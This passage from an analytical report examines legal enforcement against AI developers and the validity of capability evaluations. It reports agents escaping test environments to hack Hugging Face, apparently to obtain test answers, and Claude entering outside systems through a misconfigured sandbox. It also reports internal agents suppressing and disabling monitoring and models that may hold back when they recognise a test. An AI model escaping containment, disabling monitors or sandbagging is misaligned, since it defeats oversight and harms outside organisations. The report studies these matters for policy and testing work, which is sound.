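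Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. Three weeks is not long to answer a technical evaluation, especially if the provider wants to repeat the tests, but the provider can ask for more time.

The rules on access to the file make this harder. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential material removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, and they may not show it to the provider. The engineers who built the model could best judge whether a test was fair, but they may have to work from redacted copies. The restriction protects rivals' secrets and details of attack methods that the file may contain, but the provider can complain about it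 in court.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach, or from the end of the breach if it was ongoing. Each request for information or access restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the case relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The second ground suits AI well because researchers may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities long after its release.

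### The summer incidents and the first EU cases

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cyber security test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the model real internet access. Claude got in using fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

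OpenAI's agents overcame the barriers around them, so the company may have underestimated their abilities. Anthropic's model went through a gap that a contractor had left, so a case against Anthropic would be more about how it supervised the work.

Reports of the Commission's response give different dates, partly because there was more than one round of requests. The Commission sent general requests about safety on 29 August. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it had contacted both companies in October about the incidents. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company and dates their replies to 24 November. The August request may be one of the two, but its recipients have not been named. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected organisations in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

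Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December, or in January if the decision slipped. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported no proceedings as of 6 December. A Commission spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not amount to a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Commission can request information and test models without opening them. The Commission also has a political reason to be careful, because President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

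### Whether the research exemption applies

Any EU case over the incidents will have to address the AI Act's exclusion for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Stanciuc reports that in October legal experts questioned whether the Act covered the incidents, since both happened during testing.

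The companies' argument rests on the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. If an experimental model falls outside that definition, Article 55 imposes no duties for it, and Article 92 gives the Commission no right to test it. There is also a policy argument for this reading. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and legislators might not have wanted the Act to apply in full to every experiment.

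The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The mention of development would seem to have little purpose if the duty began only at release. The companies could reply that it covers further development of models already on sale.

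The exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so the answer may differ from model to model. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models at the time of the escape and that one of them was not released to the public. The exemption might cover only one of the two, depending on when OpenAI released the other. The same question arises for the version of Claude in each of Anthropic's incidents.

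The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on models that the companies were already selling in Europe. It could ask whether the companies' risk assessments for those models took account of what staff were learning from tests on closely related ones. The Commission would then not have to show that an unreleased model meets the definition. It would still need to show a real connection between the unreleased model and those on sale, because a security lapse in a test environment does not obviously mean that the risk assessment of a commercial product was inadequate.

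OpenAI could also argue that the attack took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. That defence would be weaker for a risk assessment that remained inadequate after that date.

If the companies' reading of the Act prevails, a developer could run its most capable model internally for months, and the AI Office could not require an evaluation or carry out its own until release. The summer's incidents showed that a model can harm outsiders before it is released.

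### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September. His office served a subpoena on 30 September. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. Bonta sued on 16 November.

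The suit makes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It concerns OpenAI's statements about safety and its agents' unauthorised access to other systems. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

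SB 53 is not one of these claims. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of the Civil Code on its title page. Neither the title page nor the opening paragraphs refer to sections 22757.12 or 22757.15, which contain SB 53's duties and penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny. SB 53 could still play a part, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws, but the state does not need it to win.

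One allegation still resembles a claim under SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under SB 53, departing from a published framework can itself be a violation. Here the state uses the departure to argue that OpenAI misled people when it told them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state thus avoids a dispute over what an ambiguous framework required, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it has to show that the public assurances were likely to mislead.

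Capability evidence plays a different role in this case than it would in an EU evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face already showed that OpenAI's models can carry out cyberattacks, so no new test is needed. The important question is whether OpenAI knew beforehand. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI's own evaluations and risk ratings are good evidence of that knowledge, and the company would find it difficult to challenge them as unrealistic or badly designed because it relied on them itself.

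The state also points out that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments. This is normal in a capability evaluation, and AISI did the same for Zero Energy. A court that treated the practice as wrongful in itself would discourage the most informative tests. The complaint is better read as claiming that removing safeguards creates a duty to contain the model properly, and that OpenAI neglected that duty.

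#### Published findings as evidence

Much of the complaint's material comes from OpenAI. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint cites both, according to the Associated Press. The state contrasts such findings with OpenAI's public assurances, which it argues were deceptive.

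The findings came out after the attack, so they cannot by themselves prove what OpenAI knew in July. To prove that, the state would need the dates of the underlying tests and of any internal warnings. The findings are more relevant to the state's request for an injunction, which depends on whether the danger is likely to continue.

The most damaging figure came from an admission to the state, not a publication. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, though it had told the public of only 27 incidents. If both numbers use the same definition, the public knew of at most about a third of the cases. But the definitions may differ. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are losses of control that the company reported, and nobody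 has confirmed that they were all cyberattacks. OpenAI may have disclosed only the more serious incidents, or may have found others later. A court would need the list of incidents and the date OpenAI identified each one.

The state says it has struggled to get this kind of detail. It says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Attorney General's office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. These are one side's allegations, but they show how much a regulator without special powers depends on the company it is investigating. The AI Office could ask to examine the models directly and threaten a fine of 3% of turnover if OpenAI obstructed it.

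#### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants OpenAI to change its practices, surrender profits, and return any money or property it obtained improperly. It also asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the group's public benefit corporation.

The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for both, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted one violation for each customer who received a misleading assurance, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. Unless the court counts violations broadly, the orders about future testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

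OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had made an extensive effort to understand misaligned behaviour, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He added that it would continue to share information with the Attorney General's office.

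OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, given Anthropic's own incidents, but TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. The complaint is also a weak legal defence, because a practice can be unfair or dangerous even if competitors share it. OpenAI may do better to dispute the nuisance claim. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and had affected no other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI could argue that this injured only one company. The state would then have to use the other incidents to show that the public at large is at risk. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

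### Other US cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Like California, it can act without an AI-specific law because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

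Internal test results could help the FTC with a deception case if they contradicted what a company had told its customers. An unfairness case would be harder, because the direct victims of the summer's attacks were mostly other organisations. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It normally obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it, so an order requiring honest reports of test results could matter more than the original case.

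Other plaintiffs are using the same disclosures. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that the state was one of 15 seeking answers from OpenAI about the July attack. Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), draws on press reports of incidents at several companies, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want an injunction rather than damages, but a developer would still have to defend itself in court.

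### Whether enforcement discourages candour

A developer that looks hard for faults in its models and publishes them gives potential plaintiffs much more evidence than a competitor that tests less or doesn't publish its findings. If courts and regulators make heavy use of published findings, developers might run fewer tests, describe the results more vaguely, or have lawyers direct the work so that they can claim legal privilege over it. The public would then lose information, and regulators would lose leads they now get for free.

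The strength of this effect depends on the legal claim. Having published its faults generally helps a company accused of deception, because it is hard to argue that the company hid them, but hurts one accused of carelessness or of creating a nuisance, because it shows that the company knew of the danger. California makes both kinds of claim, so OpenAI's reports could help OpenAI against the first kind and hurt it against the second.

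There is little direct evidence so far on whether legal action discourages developers from publishing. After receiving the subpoena of 30 September, OpenAI published both of the reports that the state now cites, which suggests that an open investigation did not deter it. But it had not yet seen them quoted in a complaint. What OpenAI and its competitors publish over the next year will be better evidence, although the effect of the lawsuits will be hard to separate from that of new disclosure laws.

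The simplest remedy is to require every large developer to publish its risk assessments, so that a candid company stands out less from a silent one. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go some way towards this, but they let developers choose the tests, so a company can comply with both and still avoid tests that might embarrass it. The Commission's power to run its own evaluations partly addresses this, because a developer that avoids a test cannot be sure that nobody else will run it.

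Lawmakers could also restrict what others may do with the evidence, as Regulation 2026/1755 partly does. Anyone who sees documents in the European Commission's file may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act, and the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets. A rival or private plaintiff therefore cannot simply take a developer's test logs from the file and build another case on them. But the Commission can still use the logs against the developer that supplied them, so the rule does not reduce developers' fear of a fine. An outside evaluator that volunteers its findings also accepts that the Commission may show them to the company under investigation.

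US aviation offers a stronger model. Pilots and others can report safety problems to a programme run by NASA, and federal rules bar the aviation regulator from using the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have covered OpenAI's October finding that internal agents could disable monitoring, if the agents had done no harm outside the company.

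This model is difficult to copy because an aviation regulator has other sources, including radar, air traffic controllers and inspectors, whereas almost all the evidence about an AI test may belong to the developer. If the protection covered every fact in a report, a company could put all its worst results into one and become nearly impossible to prosecute. A narrower rule would bar a regulator from using the report itself as proof of a breach but let it demand and use the underlying logs. Developers would gain less from this rule, but it would keep their own frank summaries from becoming the main evidence against them.

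California already gives limited protection to companies that fix a problem. Under section 1151 of its Evidence Code, a plaintiff cannot use later safety measures to prove that a defendant was negligent or otherwise at fault. The section protects the new safeguards that OpenAI introduced after July better than it protects the reports explaining why they were necessary. Extending it to prompt, complete reports of test failures that harmed nobody would be a modest change. To avoid rewarding concealment, the law could withdraw the protection from a company that left out incidents it knew about, which would discourage gaps like the alleged one between 27 and 80.

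## What a test result can and cannot show

A legal or public conclusion about an AI model goes further than the test score it is based on. The hospital developer can draw a conclusion about a general ability from 13 simulated break-ins only by assuming that the test measures the ability the rule names, that the tasks cover the relevant threats, that the sample is large enough, and that the result carries over to real use.

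Each assumption can fail while the others hold. Testing on a thousand simulated networks would give a very precise success rate, but if none of them had staff watching for intruders, the rate might be badly wrong for real hospitals. In a legal dispute, this favours whoever challenges the evaluation, because they need to discredit only one of the four assumptions.

### Construct validity and "expert-level assistance"

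Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon is a difficult example. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, and "assistance" implies a person who can do more with the help than without it.

A multiple-choice science test is evidence only about the quality of a model's answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the task is to pick the correct statements from a list. That is good evidence of expert-level knowledge. But experts write the questions in such tests, using the right technical terms and supplying the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

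In an agent task, the model has to do the work itself. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the information available at the time, and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the marking criteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a larger set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data.

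Success in these tasks would be stronger evidence of expertise than a good exam result, because the agent has to find the important facts without help. But it is hard to say what level of expertise 41% represents without results from human experts on the same tasks, because the LabBench criteria reflect one laboratory's decisions and a competent scientist elsewhere might have decided differently. Agent tasks also don't test how well a model assists a person, and a model that works well alone might still be a poor guide for a beginner.

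#### A randomised trial with novices

A randomised trial can measure AI assistance directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public one in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know each participant's group.

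The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI making it more than two and a half times as high.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Less demanding measures suggested some benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4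 times as likely, though its interval also included no effect.

Computer-based tests of models from the same period gave very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. A regulator might reach opposite conclusions about whether the models gave expert-level assistance, depending on whether they read only this study or only the laboratory trial.

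This is probably partly because laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied the participants' conversations with the models and reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) that wrong advice from the models had also contributed to many of the failures. Models released in 2026 no longer made several of the most serious errors, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with AI today.

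#### Quality of help and effect on the user

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights measured both parts of the phrase in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They defined expert-level instruction as matching the accuracy, clarity and depth of instruction from an educator with a relevant PhD and experience teaching non-experts. Specialists then rated plans that novices had written with a model's help. The researchers counted a weapon domain as over the threshold if at least 10% of the plans were rated expert-level or better.

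All four domains passed, with figures from 19% for biological weapons to 69% for chemical ones. The researchers also tested for material uplift. They defined this as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the rating scale over what novices achieved with public tools alone. The improvement had to appear both when novices wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added protections and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

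The model could therefore often give expert-level instruction without much improving novices' plans. If SB 53's phrase refers to the quality of the help, the model qualified in every domain before the added protections, but it qualified in only one if the phrase refers to the effect on the user. The wording fits the first reading better, since a tutor can give expert-level help to a student who still fails. But the law addresses models that contribute to mass casualties, which is a reason to consider the effect on the user.

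The result also depends on the 10% threshold, which the researchers chose after discussion with specialists. At 25%, the biological domain would not have passed. They set their criteria before collecting the data, so they could not adjust them to suit the results, but another developer could defend a different threshold.

What a test shows can also depend on the comparison chosen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer, Reflection, tested whether its model helped novices more than a competitor's model, Kimi K3, did. The report states that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial covered one biological agent and involved no laboratory work. Even a large trial of this design could not show whether Beam gives expert-level assistance, because the difference between the models would be zero if both gave it. The comparison measures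 only how much risk a release adds when a similar model is already available.

### Coverage of threats

A valid test of one danger is no evidence about another. The hospital developer tested whether its model could break in through the network. A score of zero out of 20 on that test would not show whether the model could help criminals write emails that persuade staff to give up their passwords.

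The Amazon study shows how researchers' choices about scope can make a test cover less than a law does. It considered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, for nuclear weapons, the transfer of materials, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Its participants all had a little scientific training, so the results may not apply to complete beginners or experienced scientists. These limits are reasonable for a single study, but a developer that relied on it to show compliance would need other evidence about the attacks and users it left out.

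Public benchmarks have much larger gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an analysis that compared almost 195,000 benchmark questions with the capabilities that concern EU regulators. The analysis found that about 62% of the relevant coverage dealt with a model's tendency to make things up and 31% with the reliability of its performance. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers and government institutes have private tests for some of these abilities, so the public record understates what evaluators examine. But outsiders cannot check a claim about loss of control by running a standard benchmark.

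Evaluators can only test for threats they have thought of. For misuse, they can try to anticipate everything a criminal would think of, with help from specialists in the relevant crime. This is harder when the attacker is a government, and harder still when the risk comes from a model acting on its own, because the model might find a method that no human has considered.

### Sample size and thresholds

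Suppose a rule applies to any model that can complete at least 20% of a certain class of cyberattacks. An evaluator draws 50 tasks at random from that class, and the model completes seven. The observed rate of 14% is below the threshold, but the result cannot settle whether the model's true rate is also below it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 26% using the Wilson method, a standard way of calculating intervals for proportions. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would complete seven or fewer of the 50 tasks about 19% of the time.

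Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many tasks. If the model completed 28 of 200 tasks, also 14%, the interval would be about 10% to 19%, just below the threshold. For an exercise as long as Zero Energy, 200 different networks would be a very large project.

Real evaluations are often smaller than this. In Reilly and colleagues' LabBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% (95% interval 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5% (33% to 49%). If a law had set a threshold at 45%, these results could not have shown with confidence whether either model was above or below it.

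A confidence interval for a test result assumes that the tasks are independent and fairly represent the class of tasks the rule covers. Evaluators usually choose tasks because they are available, safe to run and easy to mark. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in how the tasks were chosen. An interval that reflected both would often be wider than the published one.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

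An evaluator can raise a false alarm by wrongly concluding that a model is over a threshold, or miss a danger by wrongly concluding that it is under. False alarms mostly harm the developer, through delayed sales and unnecessary safeguards, but they also harm customers, such as a hospital security team that might have used the model to find weaknesses before criminals did. A missed danger mainly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital that loses its records.

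With a fixed number of tasks, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If the evaluator in the 50-task example wants no more than a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 20%, it can clear only models that complete five tasks or fewer. It would then fail to clear a model with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold, about 38% of the time. With 200 tasks, the evaluator could keep the same 5% limit and cut that false-alarm rate to about 1%.

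A rule therefore needs to specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold. A model with seven successes in 50 is not covered if the regulator must show that the whole interval lies above 20%, but it is covered if the developer must show that the whole interval lies below 20%. OpenAI took something like the second approach in its precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Who bears the burden of proof affects how much testing developers do. A small test has a wide margin of error, which helps the developer if the regulator has to prove that the model is over the threshold. If the developer has to prove that the model is under it, that uncertainty gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test. This is a good argument for putting the burden on developers when the question is whether to add safeguards. It is less persuasive for fines, because a company should not have to pay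 one when a test was inconclusive.

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and their own rules for unclear results. Because false alarms cost them money, developers have a financial reason to tolerate missed dangers, although the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation gives them a reason not to.

### Presence and absence of an ability

A model's failure in a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than success, because it may reflect poor elicitation or a model that recognised the test and held back. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) argues that evaluations establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but cannot establish an upper one.

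In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% result was an accurate record of the first test, but it was far below the limit of the model's ability.

Even with perfect tools, repeated failure does not prove that a model cannot do a task. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails 60 independent tries in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so 60 failures are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 14 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

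The 5% upper limit assumes that the 60 attempts are independent. If they were five attempts at each of 12 tasks, and the model always fails a task it has failed once, the evaluator has only 12 independent observations and the upper limit rises to about 22%. A report that gives only the total number of attempts can therefore make the evidence that the model lacks a capability look much stronger than it is.

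Developers often try to get around the problem by testing for an easier ability that they expect to appear first. If a model cannot break into a network with no defences, it presumably cannot break into a well-defended one. This gives a margin of safety only if the harder ability requires the easier one, and if the easier one appears early enough for the next round of tests to detect it before the harder one appears. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently show either.

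The claim that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound is strongest for models acting on their own, which might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. For misuse, the evaluator only has to draw out more of the model's abilities than attackers would, and can have advantages they lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. If a skilled team with those advantages fails for months, that is fairly good evidence that an ordinary criminal would fail too. This evidence weakens if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then do everything the evaluator did.

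A successful result can also mislead. In one test of AI agents that Caban discusses, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A model can also succeed because the answers leaked into its training data. Evaluators can usually rule out such errors by reading the log of a successful run and testing the model again on a new task, but they cannot tell from any log what a model would have done with better tools.

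A handful of well-documented successes at a dangerous task may be enough for a regulator to show that a model is dangerous. A developer that claims its model is safe because it lacks an ability should expect to do much more testing to show that the ability is absent, and to renew the claim when better testing tools appear.

### Errors in agent evaluations

The more an evaluation resembles real work, the more parts it has that can go wrong. Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, examined this problem in August 2026. He divides an agent evaluation into three layers: the tasks, the simulated users or surroundings, and the marking. He gives each a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that the validity of the whole can be no higher than the product of the three:

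*V*(total) ≤ *V*(tasks) × *V*(simulation) × *V*(marking)

If the tasks lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulation 20% and the marking 25%, at most 42% of the signal remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75), even though each loss looks tolerable alone.

Studies have found problems in each layer. A review of ten popular agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven. In another study, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. The simulated customers made agents look worse at hard tasks and better at moderately difficult ones than tests with real people did.

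Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between markers. The correction is essential when one outcome is rare. Suppose an agent fails 95% of its attempts at a dangerous task. An automatic marker that records every attempt as a failure will agree with a human expert 95% of the time but miss every success. A chance-corrected measure would give it zero.

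Consistent marking can still be wrong. A program that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. The evidence a developer gives regulators should therefore include a check of the marking against human judgement, as AISI does for its question sets, as well as proof that repeated marking gives the same score.

Caban proposes stricter standards when more depends on the result. On a common scale of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, he recommends at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring, and 0.80 for results that decide whether a company may release a model or has complied with a rule. A regulator could easily adopt such a standard because it only requires several people to mark a sample of the runs. But the exact figures are conventions, and Caban acknowledges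 that he did not derive 0.70 and 0.80 from data on AI.

Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a theorem. It assumes that errors in the three layers are independent, and it multiplies quantities that researchers measure in different ways. He applied it to five benchmark configurations but could not calculate a total for any of them, because none had a suitable measurement for marking. Multiplying a model's score by 0.42 would not give its true ability, because an invalid test can overstate an ability as easily as understate it.

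He chose the papers in his survey to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they may lack a proper measure more often than papers in the field as a whole. Five of the 55 also involved no marking of their own. The count of 26 is still fairly reliable, because he and three AI models coded the papers separately and largely agreed on which measure each paper used. They agreed much less on his broader finding that about 80% of the papers had used such measures wrongly, incompletely or not at all.

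### Ceilings and floors

Most benchmarks measure how often a model can solve hard problems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that this shows a model's ceiling (the best it can do) but hides its floor (what it can do every time). The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They grouped the questions into families of four closely related versions and tested 18 models.

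The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family of related questions only if a model answered every version correctly on every try, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between what it could do at least once and what it could do consistently was 80 percentage points. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

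The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five AI models had already answered incorrectly, so its error rates do not show how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. It also contains only single questions, with no long agent tasks and no dangerous ones. Its main lesson for regulation is that the choice of measure can change a result greatly. Suppose a model has a 14% chance of completing a cyberattack on each independent attempt. An evaluator who counts single attempts would report 14%, one who counts at least one success in ten attempts would report 78%, and one who requires all ten to succeed would report practically zero.

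The rule determines which of these figures matters. A capability threshold for misuse should normally use the ceiling, because an attacker who can retry without being caught needs only one success. If each failure alerts the victim, the single-attempt figure is closer to the real risk. The floor matters for safeguards, which have to work every time, and for a company's claim that its product is reliable enough for a hospital or a bank.

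A high benchmark score can support a regulator's claim that a model is capable of something dangerous while giving little support to the developer's claim that the public can depend on it. People who see a model miscount coffee mugs may also wrongly conclude that it cannot be dangerous, even though the same model can solve problems that most experts cannot.

### The proposal to declare and justify assumptions

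*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, a developer would have to explain why it believes that it has considered all the relevant threats, that a model that fails the test tasks would also be unable to cause the real harm, and that its testers have brought out the model's full ability. Claims about future models would need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

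Outside experts would review these explanations, and the developer would publish them where that was safe. Regulators could stop development if an evaluation revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with "very high probability".

Under this proposal, the hospital developer would have to write down that it had tested only attacks through the network, that its simulated hospitals had no security staff, and that it had given the model standard tools for five hours. A reviewer could then ask why it had not tested deceptive emails or whether ten hours would have changed the result. A regulator could also hold the developer to these specific statements. If the developer declared that it had used its best tools and the logs showed otherwise, the regulator could prove that the statement was false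 without proving what the model can do.

The most serious objection comes from the proposal's own analysis, in which Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, particularly for models that act autonomously. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would have to halt most work on advanced AI, whatever the tests had found. People who think the risk of catastrophe is high may welcome that result, because they believe nobody should build a system without being able to show it is safe, but those who think the risk is low will see the reporting requirement as a ban in practice. Better documentation would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much danger to accept under uncertainty.

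An honest list of the threats a developer has not tested could also help criminals. Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold such material from the public, but a company could use this as an excuse to withhold embarrassing material too. To prevent this, a regulator or outside reviewer would need to see the full version.

The reviewers would also need a standard for judging whether a list of threats is complete. Nobody can reliably calculate the probability that it is, so "very high probability" would in practice mean that a panel of experts felt confident. Developers could respond with long, general explanations that are hard to fault, much as SB 53 gives them a reason to write vague frameworks.

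A more modest version would avoid the worst of these problems. Developers would still declare their assumptions, but an unjustified one would only bar the company from using the test result to argue that its model is safe, without stopping development. The company would have to rely on something else, such as stronger safeguards or restricted access. Barnett and Thiergart support this limit on the use of evaluations as well as the power to halt development. The limit fits the evidence better than an automatic halt, because a model's failure on a test is weak proof of safety, but an unjustified assumption is not proof of danger. However, a developer could keep training a model whose abilities nobody understands, and safeguards against misuse by customers would not prevent harm from the developer's own internal use.

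## How results are distorted, and the testing standards meant to prevent it

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading score. The testers may put in too little effort, the model may have seen the answers in training, it may behave differently because it recognises the test, or the developer may publish only favourable results. Technical standards now address most of these problems, but hardly any developers are legally required to follow them.

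### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can underestimate a model's capabilities if they give it too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a well-defended hospital network on each attempt. An evaluator who tries once will record a failure 95% of the time, but a criminal who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting in at least once.

The formula overstates the chance if every attempt fails for the same reason, but understates it if the model can learn from its failures.

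Results can depend on the length of each attempt as well as the number of attempts. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports models' time horizons on a set of cyber tasks, meaning the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

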